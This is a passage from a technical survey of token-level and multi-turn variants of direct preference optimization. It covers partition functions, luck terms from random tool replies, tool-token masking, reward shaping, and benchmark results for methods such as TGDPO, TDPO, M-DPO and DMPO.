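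The step to the solution isn't exact. The 2023 proof works because the quantity to minimise is a KL divergence, the average of log(π/π*) over responses drawn from π. Here the logarithm contains π̃, but the responses are still drawn from π. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, call their policy near-optimal, and bound its total variation distance from the true optimum, a distance that never exceeds 1. If every policy involved produces responses of average length T, the bound is 2√(δCT), where δ is the largest deviation of any weight from one and C is the largest absolute token log-ratio.

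The paper's statistics show how loose the bound is. For one of its two models, preferred responses average 269 tokens, and the heaviest token in a response has on average 12.4% of the total weight, or roughly 33 times an equal share. With δ at 32, the bound falls below 1 only if no token's log-ratio exceeds about 0.00003. Any useful amount of training would produce much larger log-ratios.

A second difficulty is that a response's weights depend on the response it is compared with, because the judge reads both. Z(x) is therefore not a function of the prompt alone.

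Huang and colleagues trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one already tuned for chat, on about 60,000 preference pairs each. GPT-4o-mini judged the results:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval, raw win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 | Arena-Hard, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only, DPO | 22.9 | 17.7 | 6.54 | 38.5 |
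| Supervised only, attention weights | 21.6 | 20.2 | 6.52 | 49.7 |
| Chat model, DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| Chat model, attention weights | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |

The method had the best average rank of the 13 that Huang and colleagues compared, although it beat DPO on only five of these eight measures. Also dividing the weighted sums by length lowered the chat model's Arena-Hard score to 44.6. They suggest that this version optimises reward per token rather than total reward.

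It's less clear that the largest weights fall on the tokens that make a response good. For the supervised model, seven of the ten most heavily weighted tokens were words such as "True", "Negative" and "Yes", which resemble verdicts.

### Dropping the partition functions

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces β with β · f for each token, where f is a positive number computed from an existing token reward. To make the problem solvable, it treats each token separately, counts only its immediate reward, and draws the states from the dataset instead of the policy. Each state then has its own partition function, and these don't cancel. The preference probability is σ(φ + δ), where φ is the difference between the two responses' weighted log-ratios and δ is the difference between their weighted sums of β log Z(s_t), which nobody can compute.

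Zhu and colleagues remove δ using their Theorem 4.4, which states that σ(φ + δ) and σ(φ), as functions of the policy, have the same maxima and directions of increase and rank any two policies in the same order. This follows because δ doesn't depend on the policy being trained and σ is strictly increasing. They then redefine the preference probability as σ(φ) and build their loss from it.

The theorem is correct for a single recorded comparison, but training minimises an average over many. If judges choose AA 80% of the time and BB 20% of the time, the AA records push φ up and the BB records push it down. Removing δ from the loss changes the strength of each push but not its direction, so the minimum moves from φ + δ = log 4 to φ = log 4.

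The tree gives a complete counterexample, even with f equal to one everywhere. The first token has no immediate reward, so Z(s_0) = 1. The partition function is 3 after A and 2 after B, so δ for AA against BB is log 3 − log 2 = 0.405. If judges compare all four responses by return, the average loss with δ is lowest for a policy that starts with A 60% of the time, as the reference model does. Without δ, it is lowest at 69.2%. The policy at 69.2% is the optimal policy from the earlier sections, because the loss without δ is the DPO loss when f equals one. Removing δ gives the right answer here because the soft values telescope, which the theorem doesn't use and which fails when the weights are unequal.

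The same reasoning would justify comparing responses to different prompts without correcting for the prompts' starting values, because those values don't depend on the trained policy either. That comparison gives wrong probabilities, as the earlier example with two prompts showed.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues first train a model with ordinary DPO and use its token log-ratios, times β, as the token rewards r̂. Tokens in the preferred response get weight 1 + α · r̂, and tokens in the rejected response get weight 1 − α · r̂, where α is a small positive number. The same token in the same response can therefore get different weights depending on whether the response is preferred or rejected. This also rules out using a weighted penalty to repair the cancellation.

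The tests of this method used three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote five responses to every prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The largest model was tested again with a second reward model, making four settings in all. Across these, the method scored 2.2 to 4.3 points above DPO on Arena-Hard and 1.7 to 6.2 points above it on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench it had the higher win rate in three settings, and DPO was ahead in the fourth, 46.3% to 45.0%.

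### A different objective at each state

The earlier *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the token weights equal but changes the objective. At each state, the policy maximises the advantage under the reference model minus β times the KL divergence. The value of a token is then the average reward if the reference model writes everything that follows, whereas the soft value assumes that the best policy writes it.

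They note that the partition functions of the individual states differ between two responses, so they can't cancel as Z(x) does in DPO. They eliminate them in another way. Let Q_ref and V_ref be the reference model's action values and state values, without a penalty. The solution at a state satisfies

Q_ref(s,a) = β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + β log Z(s)

V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref(s,a) over tokens drawn from the reference model. Averaging the right-hand side in the same way gives β log Z(s) − β KL(π_ref ‖ π*). Subtracting removes Z(s):

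Q_ref(s,a) − V_ref(s) = β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + β KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s))

The left-hand sides telescope to the return minus V_ref(s_0) when summed along a response. The loss therefore has the usual log-ratios plus a new term, the sum over the response's states of the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the penalty.

Under this policy, the summed log-ratios of AA and BB in the tree differ by 1.618. Adding the divergence after A (0.059) and subtracting the divergence after B (0.291) gives 1.386, or log 4. The derivation is exact for its own objective, but it uses average rewards in place of soft values, so the policy starts with A 73.9% of the time, as found earlier, instead of the optimal 69.2%.

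To make training more stable, Zeng and colleagues then make two changes to the loss that do not follow from the derivation. Their second version multiplies the difference in divergences by a number α, set to 0.5 in most experiments, and blocks the gradient through the preferred response's divergence.

A 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained with each loss on a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. With DPO, its agreement with the preferred answers was 59.4% and the entropy of its responses was 3.2. The derived loss raised these figures to 60.1% and 4.7, and the modified loss raised them to 67.3% and 4.9. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the modification, which has no derivation.

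Later comparisons were less favourable. Zhu and colleagues found the method very close to DPO, with Arena-Hard scores of 30.2 and 30.4 in one setting and 36.7 and 36.2 in another. On their chat model, Huang and colleagues measured 41.0 for the method and 54.0 for DPO. They took DPO's settings, but not this method's, from an earlier search for the best ones, which may explain some of the difference.

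### Benchmark scores and the stated objective

Most of these experiments test whether another language model prefers the trained model's answers. They don't measure the return minus the KL penalty, so a high score can't confirm that a loss optimises that quantity. Zeng and colleagues came closer to measuring it in a test on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They plotted average reward against divergence from the reference model, and both versions of their method reached higher rewards than DPO at low divergence. But this test still compares trained networks, whose results depend on the data and the optimiser as well as the loss.

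A loss with an exact derivation can produce a poor model. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, DPO's Arena-Hard score dropped from 30.4 to 17.9, below the 21.4 of the model before preference training. Their weighted method stayed at 34.3, so it has a practical advantage whether or not the theorem behind it holds.

*PORT* (2026) justifies its weights without a new objective. It assumes that some preference data are noisy and looks for token weights that lead training to the solution ordinary DPO would reach on clean data. The cancellation holds for that target policy, so only the estimate of the weights needs defending.

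A change in weights can also act as a change in β. Shao and colleagues start their decay at the beginning of the prompt, so with γ = 0.98 and a 100-token prompt, the first token of the response already has a weight of 0.13. This is the same for both responses and doesn't disturb the cancellation, but it reduces β by a factor of about seven. Their appendix includes runs of ordinary DPO with a smaller β, on responses that the models had generated themselves:

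| Arena-Hard win rate | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | Decaying weights, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 42.4 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 56.7 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion parameters | 59.0 | 63.6 | 62.3 |

For Gemma 2, the decaying weights beat DPO at β = 0.1 by 9.7 points, but lowering β accounts for 8.5 of those points. For Mistral NeMo, DPO with the smaller β scored higher than the weighted loss.

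## What happens when users or tools write part of the text

In the derivations so far, the model wrote all the text after the prompt, and each token led to exactly one next state. In a conversation or an agent task, part of the next state comes from the user or from a tool, such as a search engine, an online shop or a program that runs code. If these replies are random, the starting value still cancels between two conversations with the same prompt, but other terms remain, and the starting value no longer equals β log Z(x).

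### The telescoping sum with random replies

A turn is the text the model writes between one outside reply and the next. Inside a turn, each token determines the next state, so the token log-ratios telescope as before. We can therefore treat a whole turn as one action a_t and let ℓ_t be β times the sum of its token log-ratios under the optimal policy.

The model has to choose its turn before it sees the reply, so the soft action value contains the expected value of the next state:

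Q*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + E[V*(s_{t+1})]

Here E is the average over the replies that could follow. The formula for the optimal policy is unchanged, so

ℓ_t = r_t + E[V*(s_{t+1})] − V*(s_t)

When we add these lines over a conversation, the expected value in each line no longer cancels the actual value in the next. Solving for the return gives

R = V*(s_0) + Σ_t ℓ_t + Σ_t ( V*(s_{t+1}) − E[V*(s_{t+1})] )

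Each term in the last sum measures how much better the actual reply was for the model than an average reply. This luck term averages zero over the possible replies. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives this identity for conversations with a reward at the end.

Now compare two conversations that start from the same prompt. Write L for the sum of the ℓ_t in a conversation and C for the sum of its luck terms:

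R_w − R_l = L_w − L_l + C_w − C_l

V*(s_0) cancels, but C_w and C_l generally differ. If the two conversations share some turns before they branch, the luck from those turns cancels too, and only the luck after the branch remains.

Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of C is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the luck terms. If each of ten replies raises or lowers the soft value by 0.5, C has a standard deviation of 1.6 and the bound is 6.3. A shift of 1.6 in the difference between two returns changes a preference probability from 50% to 83%.

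### A coin that the model does not control

Suppose that the model has only one possible action, after which a fair coin decides whether it receives a reward of 1 or 0. Let β be 1. With nothing to choose, the policy can't depart from the reference model, so there is no penalty, and V*(s_0) is the average reward, 0.5. The logarithm of the normalizer is larger:

log( ½ · exp(1) + ½ · exp(0) ) = 0.62

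The identity with luck terms still holds. After heads, the return is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, and after tails it is 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.62 follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downward, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For a random reply this means

E[V*(s′)] ≤ β log E[exp(V*(s′)/β)]

with equality only if every possible reply leads to the same soft value. The earlier proof that V*(s_0) = β log Z(x) needed the two sides to be equal at every step. With random replies, β log Z(x) is only an upper bound on the starting value, and the bound can be loose when β is small. At β = 0.1, the coin gives 0.93 instead of 0.5.

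Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the error to the false assumption that the model can control the coin. Averaging exponentials over the coin gives the best score in a different problem, where the model can also bias the coin but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. The best choice in that problem is to make heads come up 73% of the time, which gives an expected reward of 0.73 minus a penalty of 0.11, or 0.62. Levine corrects the calculation by holding the coin's probabilities fixed and allowing only the policy to change. The soft action value then uses the expected value again, and the corrected objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the normalizer.

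Policies based on the uncorrected formula choose risky options too often. Suppose the model chooses between a certain reward of 9 and a fair coin flip that gives a reward of 10 or 0. The reference model picks each option half the time, and β is again 1. The soft action values are 9 and 5, so the optimal policy picks the coin flip 1.8% of the time. The uncorrected formula averages exponentials, which gives the coin flip a value of 9.31, so its policy picks the coin flip 58% of the time.

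Minimizing the DPO loss leads to a different error on this problem. Suppose judges compare the certain 9 with whatever the coin paid, and judge by return. After heads they prefer the coin's 10 with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and after tails they almost never prefer its 0, so the coin wins about 37% of all comparisons. The model's action is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the loss doesn't distinguish the two cases and is lowest for a policy that picks the coin 37% of the time. That policy's average reward is 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the optimal one. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. The luck terms average to zero in the return, but their effects on the preference probability don't, because the logistic function is curved.

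Including the luck terms would repair the loss. The optimal policy's log-ratio for the coin is 4 lower than for the certain reward, and the luck term is +5 after heads and −5 after tails. The sums are 1 and −9, the actual differences in return. For conversations with users, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate soft values, using it to estimate C_w − C_l, and adding the result inside the logistic function. They leave this for future work and remark that it would blur the distinction between direct preference methods and ordinary reinforcement learning.

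### Tools with fixed outputs

The luck terms vanish if the text so far determines the reply. They also vanish if the reply is random but doesn't affect the soft value, such as when a tool prints the time of day in a task where the time is irrelevant.

A code interpreter usually meets the stricter condition, because the state contains the whole program and an ordinary program prints the same thing every time it runs. This holds even when the model can't predict the result of a long calculation, since the soft action value already includes the consequences of the one result that will appear. Programs that draw random numbers or read a changing web page are exceptions.

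Xiong and colleagues rely on this property to train models that solve mathematics problems with Python. They call their loss M-DPO, for multi-turn DPO, and state that it is valid only when the replies are deterministic. It is the DPO loss with the log-ratios summed over the tokens that the model wrote. (The printed equation has the preferred and rejected solutions the wrong way round. The gradient they give later has them in the right order.)

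The interpreter's output also appears in the transcript, and a careless implementation would count its tokens too. The probability that the interpreter prints a given output doesn't depend on which policy wrote the code, so it cancels in the trajectory's probability ratio and adds zero to the log-ratio. But a language model assigns its own probabilities to those tokens, and these change during training. Xiong and colleagues therefore mask the tool's tokens, which leaves them out of the loss.

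Without masking, training treats the tool's output as the model's choice. It raises the model's probability for tool outputs in successful solutions and lowers it for those in failed ones. As in the coin example, this falsely assumes that the model controls the outcome. If the model in that example had to predict the coin, and judges compared heads with tails by return, an unmasked loss would train it to assign heads a probability of 73%.

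### What masking changed in practice

The experiments used about 60,000 problems derived from the training sets of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder one. Each model could call the interpreter over at most six turns. In each of three rounds, Xiong and colleagues generated 30 solutions per problem, 20 with the current model and 10 with the one from the previous round. They then paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. They removed correct solutions that gave the answer despite an error message just before it, because the models had sometimes memorised answers that their reasoning didn't support.

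For comparison, they ran ordinary DPO in the same iterative way but counted the interpreter's tokens. Each entry below gives the accuracy on GSM8K and then on MATH, in percent:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO, tool tokens counted | DPO, tool tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion parameters | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma 1.1, 7 billion | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
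| Mistral 0.3, 7 billion | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking added 1.1 to 2.5 points. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so sampling error alone is about one point per score, but the masked loss scored higher in all eight comparisons. Masking also added 0.4 to 1.6 points in all eight comparisons for KTO, a related method that learns from solutions individually marked good or bad. Xiong and colleagues describe a case in which badly written code produced a long, abnormal output, and they argue that learning to predict such text harms the model's reasoning.

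The best scores came from replacing the reference model after each round with the latest trained model, which let the policy move further from its starting point every time. The objective in the derivation instead penalises departures from one fixed reference model. When the researchers kept the original reference model, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma reached only 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH, less than with unmasked DPO. They suspect that optimising for reward is safer in mathematics than in chat because checking an answer gives a more accurate reward. When the models had more than 16 attempts at each problem, preference training made little difference to how many problems they solved.

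### The claim that every turn needs its own normalizer

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* starts from the claim that DPO can't work over several turns, because the normalizer depends on the state and therefore can't cancel. Its argument applies the one-action formula of 2023 at every turn, with the immediate reward in the exponent:

r(s_t,a_t) = β log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + β log Z(s_t)

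Summing over the turns of a conversation leaves one term β log Z(s_t) per turn. Two conversations with the same prompt share the first term, so it cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other. The later terms usually don't cancel, because the conversations usually visit different states after the first turn.

The conclusion is correct for this formula, but the formula describes a policy that accounts only for the next reward. The optimal policy over several turns has Q*(s_t,a_t) in the exponent, which equals r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) when replies are deterministic. Every state still has its own normalizer, exp(V*(s_t)/β), but for every state after the first, its logarithm appears twice in the sum, once as the normalizer of its own turn and once, with the opposite sign, as the future value in the turn before. These terms cancel, leaving only the normalizer of the starting state, because no turn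 comes before it.

As shown earlier for the tree with A and B, normalizers based only on immediate rewards leave log 3 − log 2 in the comparison of AA with BB. When the exponent also includes future value, log 3 and log 2 appear a second time, as the values of the two first tokens, and cancel the terms from the normalizers.

The paper defines its transition function as giving one next state for each state and action. In that setting the claim fails, and the plain DPO sum over whole trajectories, with the tool's tokens masked, is exact if judges compare returns. The paper criticises an earlier method, ETO, for using such a sum. When replies are random, the sum is biased, but the luck terms rather than the normalizers cause the bias.

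### Constraining visits instead of choices

The paper's solution, called DMPO, changes the penalty. Ordinary DPO penalises differences between two policies' choices at each state. DMPO instead penalises differences in their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure d^π(s,a) is the share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later turns counting less by a discount factor γ per turn. The objective becomes

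E_{(s,a)∼d^π}[r(s,a)] − β KL(d^π ‖ d^{π_ref})

Treating the occupancy measure as a probability distribution that can take any form, the paper obtains

d*(s,a) = d^{π_ref}(s,a) · exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z

There is now only one Z, because the normalization runs over all pairs of states and actions at once. But β log Z still enters the return once per turn. DMPO removes this dependence on length by dividing each conversation's discounted return by the sum of its discount weights. Both conversations then contain β log Z once, and it cancels. The method now assumes that judges compare discounted averages instead of totals, which has the side effects described earlier for averaging over tokens.

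One step remains, because a language model outputs probabilities of actions and not occupancy measures. The chance of reaching a given turn is the product of the policy's earlier choices and the environment's replies. The replies have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel in the ratio. An early choice affects the chance of reaching every later turn, so its log-ratio enters the sum many times. In a conversation of T turns, the final loss gives turn t, counted from zero, the weight

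φ(t,T) = (γ^t − γ^T) / (1 − γ^T)

For five turns and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. They would decline even with almost no discounting, since they approach 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as γ approaches one. They also depend on the length of the conversation, so the same turn has a different weight in a five-turn conversation than in a ten-turn one. Under the original objective, such weights leave intermediate soft values in the comparison.

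The occupancy measure can't take just any form, because a policy can only act in states it has reached. In the tree, every response has exactly one first token and one second token, so without discounting, any policy spends half its time on each. No policy can match the formula for d*, which would put 28% on the first token and 72% on the second because the rewards come with the second.

The paper acknowledges that the formula may be unattainable for an arbitrary reward, because each new state is built from the previous one. It calls the loss a good approximation and says that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in dynamic multi-turn environments. It also says that DMPO is exact in many cases but does not identify them.

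### DMPO on shopping, science and household tasks

The experiments cover three simulated environments. In WebShop, an agent has to buy products that match a description. In ScienceWorld, it does elementary science experiments and is scored by the subgoals it completes. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks described in text. The preferred trajectories came from experts, and the rejected ones from a model fine-tuned on the experts' trajectories.

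Some of the model's trajectories contained repeated actions or meaningless words. In one set of tests, the researchers used these trajectories as the rejected examples and got the following average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. "New" tasks are of a different type from the training tasks.

| Test | Llama 2, DPO | Llama 2, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
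| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, usually by 0.02 or less, and DPO scored higher on familiar ALFWorld tasks with both models. DMPO has an extra setting to tune, the discount factor, for which the researchers considered ten values.

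A second set of tests excluded the noisy trajectories and compared DMPO with ETO, which applies the DPO loss in several rounds of exploration. With Llama 2, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop and ETO scored 0.698. On ScienceWorld, DMPO scored 0.724 to ETO's 0.685 on familiar tasks, and 0.617 to 0.611 on new ones.

The difference between DPO and DMPO was clearest when the researchers varied the length of the noisy rejected trajectories. On ScienceWorld, DPO's performance fell quickly as these trajectories became longer, while DMPO's was steady. The paper attributes this to length normalisation, which removes a term that grows with length. But that term comes from the new objective and doesn't appear in plain DPO with deterministic replies. The declining weights are a more direct explanation, because they reduce the influence of late turns, where an agent stuck in a loop repeats itself. On WebShop,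 the best discount factors were low when the rejected trajectories were noisy and higher when they were clean, which fits this explanation because a lower factor shrinks the late weights further.

### Segments of equal length

Ma and colleagues tested ETO and DMPO in conversations between social agents, where another language model writes the replies and chance plays a larger part. DMPO's correction made no visible difference. Both methods used the same data, so only the loss differed. On a ten-point scale for reaching the assigned goal, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.29 with ETO and 8.28 with DMPO when it talked to a copy of itself, and 8.02 and 8.00 when it talked to GPT-4o.

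They also make two theoretical objections. First, they argue that DMPO counts the discount factor twice, once in the occupancy measure and again in the return that judges compare. This is less clearly a mistake than they suggest, because the discount in the return is an assumption about judges, who may care less about later turns, and it matches the discounted reward in the objective. Second, they object that DMPO divides by length without explaining why judges would do so. The DMPO paper indeed gives no reason except that the division removes Z.

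SDPO uses the same kind of objective as DMPO, but it compares segments of equal length and adds up the log-ratios of the turns with equal weights. These weights don't follow from SDPO's own derivation, in which, as in DMPO, each turn's log-ratio should count once for that turn and once for each later turn in the segment. For three turns, this gives weights of 3, 2 and 1. The telescoping sum requires equal weights, so the token-level derivation would support the SDPO loss better than SDPO's own derivation does, if the partner's replies were deterministic and both segments ran to the end of the conversation.

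To test whether equal lengths matter, Ma and colleagues also trained on unequal segments. The scores are for conversations between two copies of the model, which scored 7.81 before preference training:

| Turns in the preferred segment | Turns in the rejected segment | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.77 |
| 5 | 3 | 8.07 |
| 1 | 3 | Training collapsed |
| 3 | 5 | Training collapsed |

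They take this as support for their theory, since β log Z doesn't fully cancel when the segments differ in length. But comparing three chosen turns with one rejected turn leaves a term of the same size as comparing one chosen turn with three rejected turns, with the opposite sign, and only the runs with longer rejected segments collapsed. Part of the cause may simply be that the loss lowers the probability of rejected text, and those runs contained more rejected text than chosen text.

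Using segments of equal length does not remove luck from the comparison. Starting both segments from a shared history removes the luck of earlier turns, but the partner's later replies are still random, and the selection of pairs makes this worse. Keeping the best of SDPO's five continuations favours conversations where the partner happened to be agreeable. In the coin example, five flips after the same action include at least one head 97% of the time, so a developer who keeps the best result will nearly always have a "good" example to pair with a tail. If the two turns differ only in wording, the loss will reward the wording that happened to precede the better result.

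### Averaging over replies

Luck in the environment's replies affects reinforcement learning differently. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that masking the environment's tokens is common there too, but reinforcement learning averages rewards over many conversations without first passing them through a logistic function. Lucky and unlucky replies therefore make the average noisier but don't bias it. The noise can still be a serious problem, and *Turn-PPO* lists it among the difficulties of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. In the paper's tests on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, training with GRPO often collapsed.

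Shani and colleagues, in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, make the same distinction between token-level DPO and conversations with people, in which a human writes tokens that the model can't control. Their algorithm still learns from comparisons of whole conversations, but it uses them to estimate each turn's value as an average over the replies that might follow, and it improves the policy with these values. They treat text written by the model alone as the special case in which the environment adds nothing.

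In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues estimate such averages by training a network on recorded conversations to predict the final reward from the conversation so far and the model's next turn. The same kind of turn leads to good results in some records and bad ones in others, so the network learns something close to the average. In the choice between a certain reward of 9 and a coin flip that gives 10 or 0, it would learn the values 9 and 5. GRPO then trains the model to write turns with high predicted values, and the cycle repeats with new conversations. Unlike soft values, these predictions are based on the current policy writing the later turns.

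The method had the highest discounted reward in five of six negotiation tasks, in which a language model with 7 billion parameters played both sides. For example, it scored 0.70 in a game about dividing items, compared with 0.56 for a version of KTO that trains on whole conversations. In the sixth task, about dividing camping supplies, KTO scored 0.54 and the new method 0.45. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of luck, because KTO was trained only on whether the two sides had reached an agreement, while the new method was also trained on how good the deal was.

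Recent work on DMPO's test environments also uses reinforcement learning. The trained baselines in *PTGPO* (2026) for ALFWorld and WebShop are PPO, GRPO and two related algorithms, none of which learns from preference pairs. For one of these, GiGPO, *SAPO* (2026) lists a score of 83.1 out of 100 on WebShop and a success rate of 86.7% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DMPO's best WebShop result, with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, corresponds to 70.1 on the same scale, but the base models and training procedures differ too much to compare the two losses from these scores.

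## What pairwise comparisons cannot determine

The starting value cancels from the DPO loss, so training on comparisons can't determine it. If every response to a prompt earned 5 more points, the starting value would rise by 5, but judges who compare returns would make the same choices, and the optimal policy would stay the same. Comparisons also don't determine how a response's return divides among its tokens, which limits what a developer can infer about a token from its log-ratio.

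### The starting value of an implicit reward

A trained model nevertheless gives every response an implicit reward, β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The normalizer for this reward is 1, because the reference probabilities cancel and the model's probabilities sum to one, so the soft value of the starting state is zero. This holds however well the model was trained, as long as the reference model gives nonzero probability to every response the trained model can produce.

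If the model is optimal for some reward, the telescoping sum shows that a response's implicit reward equals its return minus V*(s_0), the soft value of its prompt. Because this baseline differs between prompts, ranking responses to different prompts by implicit reward can put them in the wrong order by return. In the tree with A and B, BA has a return of 1.609 and an implicit reward of 0.654. The good response to the second prompt in the earlier example has a lower return, 1.386, but a higher implicit reward, 1.124. A developer who pooled responses from many prompts and kept those with the highest implicit rewards would therefore prefer the second response despite its lower return. Using implicit rewards to pick the best of several responses to one prompt is safe, because they share a baseline.

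A separate reward model has the same gap if developers fit it only to comparisons within prompts. How its scores compare across prompts then depends on how the network happens to generalise. Closing the gap requires other information, such as numerical scores for individual responses.

### Moving reward along a response

The tokens of a response raise a similar problem. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each text, and define new token rewards by

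r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the text after token a. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change, called potential-based shaping, preserves the optimal policy. For text, the proof is another telescoping sum. Over a complete response the added terms come to Φ(finished text) − Φ(s_0). If Φ is zero at every finished text, all responses to a prompt gain the same amount, −Φ(s_0), so neither the preferences nor the best policy changes. The KL penalty doesn't involve the reward and stays as it was. The soft value of each text s becomes V*(s) − Φ(s).

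Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if some Φ turns one into the other. Their definition needs a condition on Φ at finished texts but doesn't include one. For example, setting Φ to log 2 at AA and zero everywhere else would raise AA's return from log 4 to log 8, so judges would choose AA more often.

Their Theorem 1 states that every class of rewards consistent with the Bradley–Terry model contains one of the form β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]. Shaping with Φ = V*, which is zero at finished texts, produces this reward: r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s) equals β times the optimal policy's log-ratio by the one-step identity. The class has only one such member. If log-ratios serve as token rewards, the calculation that gave Z = 1 for the prompt also gives 1 for every unfinished text, so every soft value is zero. Since the soft value after shaping is V* − Φ, Φ must equal V*.

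The theorem shows that DPO can find the optimal policy for any assignment of rewards to tokens, but not that it can recover the assignment. In the tree, we can move log 2 of reward from the last token to the first whenever a response begins with A, which is shaping with Φ(A) = log 2 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The table compares the original rewards, the moved rewards and the implicit rewards.

| | Reward at the end | log 2 moved to the first token | Implicit reward |
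|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a first A | 0 | 0.693 | 0.143 |
| Reward for A after A | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| Reward for B after A | 0.693 | 0 | −0.405 |
| V*(A) | 1.099 | 0.405 | 0 |
| V*(s_0) | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0 |
| Log-ratio of a first A | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Log-ratio of A after A | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |

Moving the reward leaves the returns, Z and the optimal policy unchanged. V*(A) falls from log 3 to log 1.5 because log 2 of the reward now comes before A. The implicit rewards also lower every return by 0.956. Because this shift is the same for every response to the prompt, it cannot be detected by comparing those responses.

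The tree has six token rewards. Perfect comparison data would determine the differences among the four returns, which amount to three numbers. That leaves three numbers free, one each for the prompt, A and B. In general, there is one free number per unfinished text. Exactly one token leads to each text except the prompt, so the number of token rewards is the total number of finished and unfinished texts minus one. Comparisons determine only the number of finished texts minus one.

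Pairwise comparisons determine neither the rewards nor the optimal action values, which is consistent with the earlier lemma that the two correspond one-to-one. Adding a constant to all of a language model's logits at one state changes the action values and the corresponding token rewards, but not the probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues identify this free constant with the potential Φ.

### Log-ratios as token credit

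The log-ratios, unlike the token rewards, are the same in all three columns of the table. As advantages, they show how much a token improves or worsens the best score still within reach, but not why. The first A would have a log-ratio of 0.143 whether a judge liked it for itself or only for the endings it makes possible.

Yang and colleagues go further and treat the log-ratio as the token's reward. Their proof sums the correct formula, which contains V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1}), over the response. They observe that the remaining starting value is the same for both responses and conclude that DPO fits the log-ratio as a token reward. The log-ratios add up to the return minus a constant, but so do infinitely many other assignments of reward to tokens.

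Their method uses these scores to choose which tokens to train on. A small model trained with DPO scores every token, and a larger model then learns only from the 30% with the highest scores in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. If the rule kept half the tokens of AA instead, it would keep the second one. Under the moved rewards, both tokens earn 0.693, so the rule couldn't choose between them. The method still outperformed the alternatives that Yang and colleagues tested, so the choice of tokens can be useful even if it doesn't show what judges rewarded.

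Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, use the log-ratios in a way that shaping does justify. They first train a model π_dpo with DPO, then run PPO with this reward for each token:

β_1 log[π_dpo(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] − β_2 log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

Because of shaping, the optimum is the same whether or not the log-ratios match what judges liked about each token. A per-token reward can still make learning faster. Zhong and colleagues compare scoring whole responses with scoring each token in a simplified search for the best response of H tokens from a vocabulary of size A. With one score per response, the search may have to try all A^H responses, while a score per token lets it discard every response that shares a bad beginning. In their example with two possible tokens and three positions, this cuts the maximum number of trials from eight to four.

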